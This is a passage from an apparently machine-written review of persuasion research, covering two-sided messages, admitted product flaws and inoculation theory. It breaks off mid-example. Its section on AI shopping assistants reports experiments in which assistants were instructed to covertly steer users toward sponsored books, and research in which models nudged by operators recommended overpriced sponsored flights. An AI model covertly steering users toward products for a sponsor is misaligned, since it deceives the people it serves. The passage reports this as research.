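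The third experiment, with 150 people, used an unfamiliar issue to control what the audience knew. Some participants received counterarguments beforehand, and the others received none. Among those who received them, a message that acknowledged the counterarguments at the start was more persuasive than one that acknowledged them at the end or never mentioned them. Among the others, the message that acknowledged them at the start was the least persuasive of the three.

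Neither of the simpler explanations covers all of these findings. Acknowledging an objection without answering it helped with people who already had the objection in mind. Discounting can account for that, but this benefit should not appear if two-sided messages help only by supplying answers. The harm from a poor refutation is easier to explain in terms of objections and answers, because even a poor reply admits that the objection exists, which should reduce discounting. Both processes may well be at work. If so, their relative importance would depend on what the audience knows and how good the reply is.

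#### Weston's civil defence experiment

Weston's 1967 doctoral experiment distinguished familiar objections from unfamiliar ones within the same message. The 240 students read about the American programme for protecting civilians in a nuclear war, a subject on which few of them had firm views. The subject involved three issues: fallout, firestorms and recovery after an attack. In the first session, each student read arguments on two of these issues, either all favourable to the programme or all unfavourable. The arguments shifted opinion in the intended direction, so every student now had a position and two arguments for it.

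A week later, a different experimenter gave the students a message that argued for the opposite position. Half of them read a one-sided message. The other half read a refutational message, which gave a weakened version of each opposing argument and then the case against it. The message covered one of the two issues the student had already met, both of them, or both plus the third. There were 40 students in each of the six groups, and their average attitude change was:

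| Issues covered by the second message | One-sided | Refutational |
|---|---|---|
| One familiar issue | .135 | .590 |
| Both familiar issues | .635 | 1.010 |
| Both familiar issues and a new one | .615 | .460 |

When the students already knew the objections, refuting them helped, whether the message dealt with one issue or two. When the refutational message also raised and answered an objection that was new to them, its effect fell by more than half. Adding the third issue to the one-sided message made almost no difference, which suggests that the new objection, rather than the extra length, weakened the refutational message. Weston didn't test that last comparison, but a rough calculation from his figures puts it just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

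The new objection made the message less persuasive even though it came with a reply, which is evidence against the view that a refutation always removes more doubt than it creates. Weston's explanation was that people learn nothing from an objection they already know, so a speaker can raise it with little harm, whereas a new one gives them another reason to keep their opinion. He concluded that a two-sided message should raise only objections the audience has already heard.

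He had expected credibility to explain the benefit of refutation, as the discounting hypothesis implies, but it didn't. Students rated the source's trustworthiness almost identically after the one-sided and refutational messages (4.81 and 4.78), and their ratings of its competence (4.91 and 5.15) did not differ significantly. Controlling for credibility would therefore not have accounted for the benefit.

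This is evidence against discounting, but it is weaker for competence than for trustworthiness. Two of the four competence scales were left out of the questionnaire by mistake. The .24-point difference in competence is also equivalent to an *r* of about .10, which is as large as most effects in this field, and a sample of 240 students would give only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Trustworthiness, which should suffer when a speaker hides the other side, showed no sign of a difference. That is hard to reconcile with Chu's finding about perceived bias, unless readers can think a message is slanted without thinking its author is less honest.

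Weston also summarises an earlier experiment by Insko (1962), in which familiarity with the issue made both kinds of message less persuasive but weakened the one-sided message more. This is consistent with the other studies, in which a one-sided message lost the most persuasiveness when the audience knew what it left out.

### How far to trust these experiments

The experiments that compare audiences are few and small. Hass and Linder's three experiments had 368 participants in total, split among several versions of a message and different kinds of audience. Showing that sidedness works differently in two audiences means estimating the difference between two effects, which takes about four times as many people as estimating a single effect of the same size. Reliably detecting a gap like the one between Allen's .082 and .002 would require around 4,900 people. Studies with 150 or 240 participants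 can find only much larger differences, and those that became well known for finding one probably exaggerated it.

The most informative of these studies also had to create its audience's knowledge in the laboratory. Weston's students got their objections from a stranger's pamphlet and had held them for a week. A cyclist on Mill Road who nearly had an accident at a roundabout has the same kind of objection from experience, and may not give it up after reading one paragraph about a separate path.

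Even so, familiarity with the opposing arguments is a better candidate than agreement or schooling for what makes audiences respond differently. It might also explain why agreement and schooling made so little difference in O'Keefe's review. Many people who agree with a speaker know the opposing arguments, and many who disagree don't know the arguments for their own view. If familiarity is what counts, a researcher who sorts audiences by opinion or years of school will group informed and uninformed listeners together and find a weak effect or none. But Allen's complaint about elaboration applies here too. Familiarity is just as easy to use as an explanation after the fact, and testing it requires experiments that measure what people know before they read the message.

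The resident of Mill Road could easily find out which objections readers already know by checking the local paper. If it has been full of complaints about the roadworks, most readers will notice if the leaflet ignores them, so it should answer them well. For persuasion, it is probably best to leave out an objection that nobody else has thought of, even though that objection might be the most useful part of the leaflet to a neighbour deciding whether the town should build the roundabout.

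## Advertisements and sellers that admit drawbacks

A company may have more reason than the Mill Road resident to raise an objection that nobody else has thought of. Shoppers expect companies to hide faults, so they give less weight to a company's praise of its own product. If a company volunteers that its new vacuum cleaner is noisy, shoppers learn about the noise, but they also learn that the company is willing to admit a fault.

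### How an admission could pay for itself

In 1974 Settle and Golden applied attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour, to advertising. When an advertisement says a vacuum cleaner has the strongest suction in its class, a shopper can suppose that the suction really is that strong or that the company just wants to sell vacuum cleaners. The wish to sell is enough to explain the claim, so the claim is weak evidence that the suction is strong. But the wish to sell doesn't explain why the company would also admit that the vacuum cleaner is noisy. The shopper may conclude that the company is describing the product as it is, and then believe the claim about suction too.

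Settle and Golden compared advertisements that claimed superiority for every feature with others that disclaimed it for a few less important ones. Readers had more confidence in the remaining claims when the advertisement included these disclaimers. Smith and Hunt (1978) likewise found that sellers seemed more credible when they claimed superiority for some features and disclaimed it for others.

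However, the admission also costs something, because the shopper now knows about the noise. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the shopper thinks that half of all companies are frank, and believes only the frank ones. Of the frank companies with a noisy cleaner, 60 per cent would mention the noise, compared with 20 per cent of the others. After the admission, the probability that this company is frank is:

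(.5 × .6) / (.5 × .6 + .5 × .2) = .75

If strong suction is worth an extra £40 to the shopper, the claim was worth £20 at 50 per cent trust and is worth £30 at 75 per cent. The admission therefore pays if the noise puts the shopper off by less than £10. More generally, it pays when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *c*

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shopper's trust without and with the admission, *V* is the value of the company's claims if they are true, and *c* is how much the drawback lowers the product's value to the shopper.

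A shopper who has already heard about the noise from a friend has allowed for it, so *c* is zero and the admission costs nothing. This shopper would also notice if the company kept quiet, and trust would then fall to .33, since 40 per cent of frank companies and 80 per cent of the others would say nothing about the noise. The admission is worth about £17 with this shopper. This agrees with the experiments in which one-sided messages did worse when people knew what the speaker had left out.

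### Credibility without extra persuasion

O'Keefe's 1999 review analyzed advertisements separately from other messages and found that nonrefutational two-sided advertisements made the advertiser more credible than one-sided ones did, but were not dependably more or less persuasive. In terms of the inequality, the trust that advertisers gained roughly offset the harm from the faults they admitted, on average. O'Keefe's overall average of −.05 for nonrefutational messages includes these advertisements, so unanswered drawbacks must do somewhat more harm outside advertising than that figure suggests.

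Refutational advertisements did not differ reliably from one-sided ones. Few experiments had tested them, so this may only reflect a lack of data. But the attribution account suggests why refutation might help advertisers less than other speakers. If the company mentions the noise and then explains that powerful motors are always loud, the shopper can attribute the second statement to the company's wish to sell the cleaner.

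Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising also found a gain in credibility, but O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded it because it counted the same participants more than once. If 100 people answer three questions about an advertiser's honesty and a reviewer enters the answers as three separate effects, the experiment gets three times its proper weight, and the average looks more precise than it is. O'Keefe's review is therefore the safer guide to whether the advertisements persuade.

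A message that gains credibility may still persuade for some other reason. *Understanding two‐sided persuasion* (Eisend, 2007) compared several explanations using the combined results of earlier studies. It averaged the correlations between each pair of variables, such as sidedness and credibility or credibility and attitude, and tested whether each proposed chain of causes would produce all of those averages. The simple attribution model held up well across studies. Models in which shoppers think hard about the arguments fit the data better once Eisend added a route that takes less effort, in which the number of arguments seems to matter more than their quality.

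This supports the attribution account, but a correlation between credibility and attitude could also arise because people who like a product come to think well of the company that makes it. Combining studies doesn't remove that problem. Credibility did not explain the benefit of refutation in Weston's civil defence experiment, but his students were reading pamphlets and had no seller to suspect.

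### Which faults are safe to admit

In *An Integrative Framework for Understanding Two-Sided Persuasion*, Crowley and Hoyer (1994) tried to explain why experiments on two-sided advertising had produced conflicting results. They proposed that the outcome depends on how important the negative attribute is, how it relates to the product's other attributes, how much negative information the advertisement contains, and where that information appears. They built the framework on earlier research, so evidence for each condition has to come from other studies.

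#### Importance and amount

An important fault raises *c*, so a seller has to gain more trust to make up for it. Advertisers can choose a mild fault to admit, but customers who write reviews have no reason to be so gentle. Bocconi University's *even single negative review can sink good product* summarises data from a large British online retailer. Among shoppers who scrolled down to the reviews, the probability of buying was 41.8 per cent lower when there was one negative review than when there was none. Only about a fifth of visitors scrolled that far, so overall demand fell by about 8.4 per cent. A reviewer's complaint also doesn't improve the seller's reputation for honesty, because the seller didn't volunteer it.

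Crowley and Hoyer drew on theories of optimal arousal, which hold that people enjoy moderate surprise more than none or a great deal. The invented example also favours a moderate number of admissions, but because each one adds less trust than the one before. If the company admits a second fault that is as telling as the first, the shopper's trust rises from .75 to .90, and a third raises it to about .96. The first admission is worth £10, the second £6 and the third about £2.60. If each fault puts the shopper off by £5, the company should admit only two.

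#### Whether the seller had a choice

If the law requires every manufacturer to print a noise rating on the box, honest and dishonest companies will both print it. The shopper's trust therefore stays at 50 per cent, and a company with a noisy product loses sales without getting any credit for honesty.

*From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* (Meng, Ji and Sun, 2026) reports three online experiments on food ordering. A brand that voluntarily drew attention to an unfavourable attribute of one product, such as high sugar or caffeine, gained more trust for another product than a brand that promoted the first. But a plain, objective description of the first product led to about the same responses to the second as the admission did, although the admission produced more trust in the brand's reliability. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding promotional claims about the first product.

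Admitting a drawback built less trust when people did not expect that drawback in that type of product. Meng and colleagues also found that trust in the brand was linked to the intention to buy the second product. As with the vaccine messages that reduced anger, this indirect link does not establish that more people would buy. The experiments did not compare voluntary admissions with compulsory ones, so they did not test the point about the noise rating.

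#### Faults that imply a benefit

Admitting some drawbacks makes another claim more believable. People tend to assume that a rich, creamy ice cream is high in calories, for example, so an advertiser who admits the calories gives them a reason to believe the ice cream is creamy. Pechmann (1992) used ice cream in *Predicting When Two-Sided Ads Will Be More Effective Than One-Sided Ads* and found that a two-sided advertisement did better when the good and bad attributes were related in this way than when they were unrelated.

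This differs from the attribution account because the shopper doesn't need to trust the company any more than before. The shopper only needs to believe the calorie figure, which hardly anyone would invent. The noisy vacuum cleaner might benefit too, if shoppers think strong motors are loud.

### The blemishing experiments

Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, argued that a fault can help even when it implies nothing good and the seller gets no credit for candour. They expected a minor flaw to help if people were paying little attention and heard about the flaw after something good. They reasoned that inattentive people form an impression quickly and stick to it, so a small piece of contrary information makes them glance back at the good points, which then seem even better.

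In the first experiment, 141 people read about a pair of hiking boots with an orthopaedic sole, a five-year warranty and other attractions. One version included "comes in many colors", which the other replaced with "comes in only two colors", so both versions listed the same number of attributes. This matters because Eisend's results suggest that inattentive people may be impressed by the number of points alone. The researchers asked some readers to count how often they looked away from the screen, to keep them from concentrating.

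In the second experiment, an experimenter on a university campus offered 235 students chocolate bars at half price on a hot day. Some students also saw and heard that the bar was slightly broken. The researchers approached students either just before an exam, when they were preoccupied, or as they walked around campus. In the third experiment, 83 people read about champagne glasses with an elegant design, and some also read that the glasses did not come in a hard box. The researchers used a questionnaire to separate the participants who tend to think in broad impressions from those who go into detail.

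| Product and measure | Attention | Good points only | With a minor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots, interest in buying (1 to 7) | Low | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| | High | 4.24 | 3.36 |
| Chocolate, bars bought per student | Low | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| | High | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Glasses, willingness to try (1 to 5) | Low | 2.74 | 3.83 |
| | High | 3.94 | 2.83 |

In every case, mentioning the flaw helped with inattentive people and hurt with attentive ones by roughly the same amount. Averaged over the two levels of attention, interest in the boots was 3.77 without the flaw and 3.81 with it, and the averages for the other two products were also nearly equal. A seller who doesn't know how closely customers are paying attention would therefore gain almost nothing from mentioning the flaw, which is close to what O'Keefe found for advertisements in general.

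A fourth experiment, with 136 people, varied whether they read a description of the boots before or after seeing a picture of them beside a slightly damaged shoebox. Inattentive people liked the boots more if they saw the picture after the description (2.17 against 1.45 on a scale from −3 to 3), and they also thought the box was less damaged. The order made no difference for attentive people (1.87 and 1.88).

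#### Is it really different from candour?

Another possible explanation is that the flaw made the seller look honest. Ein-Gar and colleagues replied that a student has no reason to trust someone more for offering a broken chocolate bar, and that if honesty were the explanation, revealing the flaw first should work at least as well as revealing it later. They also ran a study with 75 inattentive people, who found the seller about as honest and credible whether or not they saw the damaged box.

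The first two arguments are better than the third. With about 25 people in each group, a study has roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting a difference in credibility equivalent to an *r* of .10. The damaged box is also an odd test of candour, because nobody in the study admitted the damage, which simply happened to be visible in the picture.

Another possible explanation for the broken chocolate bar result is that the damage accounted for the low price. Ein-Gar and colleagues point out that making this connection takes some thought, but the damage put off the students who had attention to spare.

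#### How solid is the effect?

The statistical evidence for each comparison is weak. The six comparisons in the table have *t* values (the difference divided by its standard error) between 1.92 and 2.25, and the usual two-sided test requires about 1.97 for significance. If the true effects were as large as the reported ones, such comparisons would reach significance only slightly more than half of the time. Five significant results out of six, with the sixth just short, are possible, but the true effects are more likely to be smaller than reported.

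There seem to be few independent replications of the blemishing effect. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research* page, part of an atlas of replication attempts, listed 38 studies from that journal in August 2026, and the blemishing paper was not among them. For 24 of the 38, every labelled attempt had failed, and only seven had a clear success. That is a poor record for this kind of research, but we can't apply the failure rate to the blemishing effect, because researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt. One of the failures concerned a related claim, that experts can become more persuasive by expressing uncertainty.

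### Honesty as a sales technique

A seller who understands the inequality will look for a trivial fault to admit alongside a large claim. A company might admit that its vacuum cleaner comes in only one colour and hope that shoppers will then believe what it says about the battery. The admission is true but gives shoppers almost no information about the product, and they trust the company more because of a statement it chose for that purpose.

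Ein-Gar and colleagues similarly suggest that marketers mention minor shortcomings after the good points, in places where people can't or won't think hard, such as bus posters and pop-up banners. Their own experiment shows how this could persuade people to buy more without the product being any better. The students waiting for an exam bought about twice as many bars when the chocolate was broken, at the same price.

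In principle, shoppers could protect themselves by trusting admissions less as the technique spreads. If devious companies mentioned the noise as often as frank ones, the admission would no longer help shoppers tell them apart, and the shopper's trust would stay at 50 per cent. But shoppers would have to think about the seller's motives and notice what the seller has left out, such as a battery that fails after a year.

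Shoppers often judge a product on the information in front of them and overlook what is missing, which researchers call omission neglect. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* reports four experiments in which people in a good mood were more sensitive to gaps in product descriptions and less willing to buy when something important was missing. Admitting a trivial drawback might make shoppers less likely to notice such gaps, by giving the impression that the seller has covered the drawbacks, but these experiments did not test that.

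### AI shopping assistants

The attribution account depends on shoppers suspecting the seller, and the commercial motive may be much harder to see in a chatbot's answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google brought advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Yet a chatbot's answer can read like advice from a well-informed friend. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79 per cent of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini.

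*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on disclosure. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or an AI assistant. They had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a random choice would be sponsored 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the products a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed no bias.

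| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

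The warning and the labels together lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors of the two percentages, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from no reduction to a reduction of 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left about half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

The detection figures probably understate how many people saw the labels, because the question was about bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people who knew a book was sponsored may not have considered that bias. If so, people learned about the motive from the labels without coming to distrust the recommendation.

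The assistant that hid its intentions persuaded fewer people than the one with labels. This isn't good evidence that honesty helps, since an assistant trying to escape notice presumably had to push less hard. Comparing the two assistants that persuaded openly is a better test, and it showed that disclosure reduced persuasion slightly or not at all.

Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book was similar in all five conditions, between 30 and 39 per cent. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five points in each of the three conditions with a persuasive assistant, including the one with labels. Some people apparently minded having been steered, even though they had been warned at the start.

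Admitting a sponsor differs from admitting a fault. A company that mentions its cleaner is noisy gives shoppers a reason to think it isn't just saying whatever will make a sale, whereas a sponsorship label confirms that someone is paying for the recommendation. On the attribution account, the label should reduce trust in what follows, though its candour may restore a little. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites work by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could reduce what people would pay for products recommended by AI, relative to human recommendations. How clearly a disclosure shows the profit motive may therefore matter more than whether there is a label.

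Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain and colleagues, 2011) found that people who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and that listeners did not discount it enough. The FORRT page lists one successful replication. Something similar could happen with an AI assistant, even if it didn't feel that disclosure had given it permission to exaggerate, because its operator could strengthen the sales pitch to offset the disclosure.

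*LLMAdBench* (2026) isolates the label more carefully. It compares versions with the same question, answer and advertisement, varying only where the advertisement appears and whether it is marked "Sponsored". But it records which version people prefer, and someone might well prefer the labelled version and be just as likely to buy the product.

None of these experiments had an AI assistant volunteer a fault in a product it was trying to sell. The nearest evidence is *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a usability study with seven participants, in which a neutral tone and visible sources reassured people. One participant liked that the chatbot did not congratulate them on their choice. Two raised the possibility that a commercial version would steer them toward more expensive products. With so few people, these comments can only suggest what a larger experiment should measure.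 That experiment would need to compare the same assistant with and without the admission of a fault, using products of known quality, so that researchers could tell whether any extra trust led people to better products or just to the promoted ones.

Buyers can also ask for a comparison instead of waiting for the seller to be candid. *Just Ask for a Table* describes earlier research in which most of 23 AI models, after a mild nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It reports that a request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, defeated sponsored recommendations in the twelve models tested.

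## Inoculation: refuting an argument before the audience hears it

Most of the experiments so far measured opinion soon after a message, before anyone had argued back. A company that keeps quiet about its noisy vacuum cleaner may do well until a rival's advertisement mentions the noise. Speakers who expect an opponent therefore have another reason to raise the opposing arguments themselves, because doing so may make the audience harder for the opponent to win over.

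Inoculation deliberately builds this resistance by exposing people beforehand to weakened opposing arguments and their refutation. The idea goes back to an experiment Lumsdaine and Janis published in 1953, in *Resistance to "Counterpropaganda" Produced by One-Sided and Two-Sided "Propaganda" Presentations*.

### The same talk, with and without an opponent

Lumsdaine and Janis played American high school students a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. Some students heard a one-sided version, and others heard a version that also raised opposing arguments. A week later, half of each group heard a second talk arguing the opposite.

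The researchers took the percentage of students who had moved toward the first speaker's position and subtracted the percentage who had moved away from it. The results, in rounded percentage points, were:

| First talk | No opposing talk | Opposing talk a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | About 65 | Close to 0 |
| Both sides | Nearly 70 | Over 60 |

Without the opposing talk, the two versions were about equally effective. The opposing talk removed nearly all of the one-sided version's effect but little of the other version's.

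The difference appears only after the attack because, until then, the one-sided group has heard nothing against the speaker's conclusion. The opposing talk then gives them several new reasons to change their minds and no replies to those reasons. Students who heard both sides already knew some of the reasons when they reached the conclusion, so they have less cause to reconsider when they hear them again. Lumsdaine and Janis described such listeners as "inoculated". Weston's finding that people learn little from an objection they already know fits this account.

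Loss of trust could produce the same pattern, because a student who learns from the second speaker what the first one left out may stop believing the first one. The four results don't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show which part of the two-sided talk protected the students. The talk argued for the conclusion and also discussed the other side, and the protection might have come from either part or from the combination.

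### McGuire's theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea into a theory in the early 1960s. He started with "cultural truisms", which are beliefs that almost everyone in a society holds and nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a truism attacked is very confident of it but has no practice in defending it. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy until the first infection.

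More arguments for the truism should do little good, since the person thinks it is obviously true and sees no reason to study them. A counterargument can supply a reason by showing that the belief is open to attack. Researchers call this sense of vulnerability "threat". In another paper from the series, McGuire specified that the counterargument must stimulate a person's defences but be too weak to overcome them.

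The refutation then makes that counterargument less plausible. The person, now aware that the belief is vulnerable, also starts to look for reasons to hold it. McGuire expected this search to take time, because the person has had no practice defending the belief.

If the theory is right, refuting arguments against a truism should protect it better than giving arguments for it. The protection should also extend to arguments that the refutation didn't mention, because it comes partly from the person's own efforts to defend the truism. The explanation that people just remember the reply they read doesn't predict this wider protection.

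### The early experiments

In 1961, McGuire and Papageorgis tested whether supporting arguments or refuted counterarguments better protect beliefs from attack. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports that students rated four truisms above 13 on a 15-point scale of belief. They received supporting arguments for some truisms and counterarguments with refutations for others, then read a strong attack a few days later. Their beliefs weakened less when they had received refutations than when they had received supporting arguments or no preparation. The original article gives too few statistics to calculate the effects exactly, but Fransen and colleagues' estimates are equivalent to an *r* of about .40 for refutation compared with no preparation, and .32 compared with support.

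Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) then tested the broader prediction that refuting some counterarguments would help people resist others. McGuire reports a highly significant effect, although people resisted the refuted arguments better than the new ones.

McGuire's own 1961 experiment is the most informative of the three because it combined these comparisons and he published all the averages. The 168 psychology students, who thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking, read passages of about 600 words and underlined the main point of each paragraph. On the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, for example, a supportive passage explained that check-ups catch illness early, while a refutational passage answered the objection that check-ups would overwhelm medical services. The attack developed two objections in detail, either the two that the student had seen refuted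 or two others.

Averaged over four health beliefs, the results on the 15-point scale were as follows, for students who read the defence before the attack:

| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Support | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Support, then refutation | 12.40 | 11.68 | 11.30 |
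| Refutation, then support | 12.85 | 11.35 | 11.19 |

The attack alone lowered belief by 2.50 points. Refutation prevented nearly nine tenths of that damage when the attack used the refuted arguments, but almost none when it used new ones. Support prevented about a quarter of the damage, but this effect was not statistically significant. Support and refutation together prevented about half of the damage from new arguments and a little more of the damage from the refuted ones.

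The combined defence most closely matches a refutational two-sided message, because McGuire's refutational passages gave no independent reasons for the belief. The result suggests that the refutations protect against the arguments they address, while the positive case helps against the others.

In the column without an attack, support produced the strongest belief of any defence and refutation produced the weakest. But refutation protected belief much better against the arguments it covered. A communicator who chose the passage that produced the strongest belief immediately would therefore have chosen the wrong one for an audience about to hear those arguments.

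The right choice depends on how likely the attack is. Let *p* be the probability that the audience will hear the arguments a speaker could have refuted, with no attack otherwise. On McGuire's averages, refutation gives the stronger final belief if

11.30(1 − *p*) + 12.16*p* > 13.48(1 − *p*) + 10.54*p*

which holds when *p* is above about .57. That threshold is only as good as the averages, and some of them rest on as few as 24 students. There is also a sign of noise in the refutation row, where belief was higher after the attack than without one. Different students supplied the two averages, and it is hard to believe that the attack made the belief stronger.

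#### Before or after?

McGuire found that refuting an attack after students had read it worked about as well as refuting it beforehand, although the vaccine analogy suggests that the refutation has to come first. Students who read the attack and then a refutation of it ended at 12.31, compared with 12.16 for those who read the refutation first. With the combined defences, refuting afterwards did somewhat better (11.93 against 11.40), though that difference could easily be chance.

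McGuire ran the whole experiment in one two-hour session, which may explain why the order hardly mattered. He also thought it explained why refutation failed to protect people against new arguments. Two earlier experiments that did find this protection had left two days or a week between defence and attack, long enough for people to think of their own reasons. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow with time, then fade as people lost the motivation to prepare.

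He proposed this explanation after the fact, as a hypothesis. He also doubted that the results would carry over to controversial topics. People who know that others disagree already have a motive to defend their view, so they might use supporting arguments readily and avoid reminders of the other side's best points. Everyone on Mill Road knows the roundabout is disputed, so the results may not apply there.

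### Sixty years later

Fransen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 Dutch students, following a preregistered plan. They had trouble finding truisms, because average belief in the original four ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 in a pilot test, below the required 13. They kept the original claim that antibiotics have been of great benefit, with its sixty-year-old texts, and added a modern claim about the importance of investing in education.

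Students read either refutations, supporting arguments or nothing, and then rated the claims. Two to seven days later they read an attack and rated the claims again. The averages for the two topics together were:

| First session | Before the attack | After the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Support | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

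Fransen and colleagues replicated the original result when they measured resistance by how far belief fell after an attack. Refutation reduced the drop by 0.82 points compared with no preparation, and by 1.00 compared with supportive arguments. This is good evidence because the sample was large and the researchers committed to their analysis beforehand.

However, the refutation group also started lower, so its smaller fall partly reflects belief it had lost before the attack. Someone defending a belief would care more about where people ended up, and on that measure the advantages were 0.60 and 0.54 points, each equivalent to an *r* of about .14. Support seems to have raised belief slightly at first, and the attack then removed the gain.

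The result also differed by topic. For education, belief fell by 1.74 points after refutation and 3.04 after no preparation. For antibiotics, it fell by 1.06 and 1.40, and the difference was not significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the old texts may no longer have been credible. If so, the quality of the refutation matters, as it did when Hass and Linder's inadequate refutation backfired.

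The researchers could have exaggerated the effect by excluding 188 students whose belief in either claim was below 10 after they read the first texts. If the refutational essays had greatly weakened some students' beliefs, those students would have been excluded from the comparison. The refutation group ended up no smaller than the others, so this probably didn't make much difference.

### The 2010 meta-analysis

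Banas and Rains combined 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. Their averages, as Fransen and colleagues report them, convert to a correlation (*r*) of about .21 for inoculation compared with no treatment and .11 compared with a supportive message. If half of all listeners resist an attack, about 60 per cent of an inoculated audience would resist it, compared with 40 per cent of an unprepared one. If the second audience had read supporting arguments instead, the figures would be about 55 per cent for the inoculated audience and 45 per cent for the other.

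The smaller figure is the better test of the theory, since a supportive message also gives people information and makes them think about the topic. Only about half of the studies included that comparison. The meta-analysis also omits McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics.

The averages are closer to the 2023 replication than to the estimates for 1961. Many of the later studies used contested topics, where McGuire expected refutation to have less of an advantage. Early experiments on an effect also tend to overestimate it.

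#### What the review did not confirm

Banas and Rains found no significant difference in how well inoculation protected against attacks that used the refuted arguments and attacks that used new ones. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, cites this as "umbrella protection" that covers arguments the treatment never addressed. That describes the average fairly, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the protection is equal. McGuire had found a very large difference when the attack came immediately after the treatment.

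Komissarov also writes that McGuire and later meta-analyses consistently found supportive defences weaker than refutational ones. Banas and Rains's average supports this, but McGuire's 1961 results support it only for attacks that repeated the refuted arguments. Against attacks that used new arguments, supportive defences did slightly better than refutational ones, though not significantly.

The evidence on threat is weaker still. Banas and Rains did not find significantly more resistance where there was more threat, although textbook accounts treat threat as what starts the process. In *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), a later experiment on New Year's resolutions, inoculation messages made people feel threatened but did not protect their attitudes, confidence or intention to keep the resolution.

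That is one experiment, and threat might be necessary but not enough, because people may also need to think of replies. In *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), people inoculated on one topic argued back more against attacks on other topics, and their attitudes changed less on two of the three topics the treatment had not covered. The researchers attributed the protection mainly to this arguing back. But as with the anger that vaccine messages reduced, this link doesn't show that arguing back caused the resistance.

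### How long it lasts

McGuire predicted that protection would grow before it faded, but Banas and Rains's meta-analysis did not support this. They found about the same resistance whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and less after two weeks. Hammel (2025), in *Pre Bunking and Debunking*, also reports that resistance almost always decays after about two weeks.

In *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* (2025), Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people and found that inoculation by text or video could still work after a month. The effects of inoculation by game seemed to fade faster. Boosters that helped people remember the original lesson slowed the decline.

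The success of those boosters suggests that people lose their resistance partly because they forget what they learned. McGuire's theory puts more weight on motivation, so a booster based on it would warn people about a new attack instead of repeating the lesson. The two approaches could work together. It would make sense for a resident who speaks about the roundabout a month before the vote to send out a short reminder of the replies in the final week.

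### From refuting arguments to teaching techniques

No organisation can refute every false claim online before it appears, so many researchers have turned to teaching people to recognise the techniques that misleading messages have in common. Prebunking now usually means this kind of teaching, although it can also mean refuting a specific claim in advance.

One field experiment placed 90-second videos in the advertising slot before YouTube clips. According to Komissarov, the videos showed about 5.4 million users weakened examples of emotional language, false choices between two options and scapegoating, at around five cents a view. Viewers were then better at identifying manipulative content. In another project, the game *Bad News*, players play a producer of misinformation and use the techniques themselves.

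Komissarov says the game shows that active participation gives stronger protection than passive exposure, but Hammel concludes that neither form is clearly superior. Fransen and colleagues also note that the reading and writing versions in McGuire and Papageorgis's 1961 study produced much the same results.

Fransen and colleagues also argue that teaching people about manipulation techniques works by a different process from McGuire's. His refutations were meant to strengthen a belief the person already held, and he measured whether that belief survived an attack. A video about scapegoating isn't meant to strengthen any particular belief. It helps only if viewers recognise the technique when they meet it and then give the message less weight, but people can recognise manipulation and still be influenced by it.

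### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Suppose that a reader sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. Before training, the reader rejects 60 of the false headlines and 20 of the true ones. After training, the reader rejects 70 false headlines. That looks like an improvement, but it depends on what happened to the true ones:

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Difference |
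|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| After training, if judgment improved | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| After training, if only suspicion rose | 70 | 30 | 40 |

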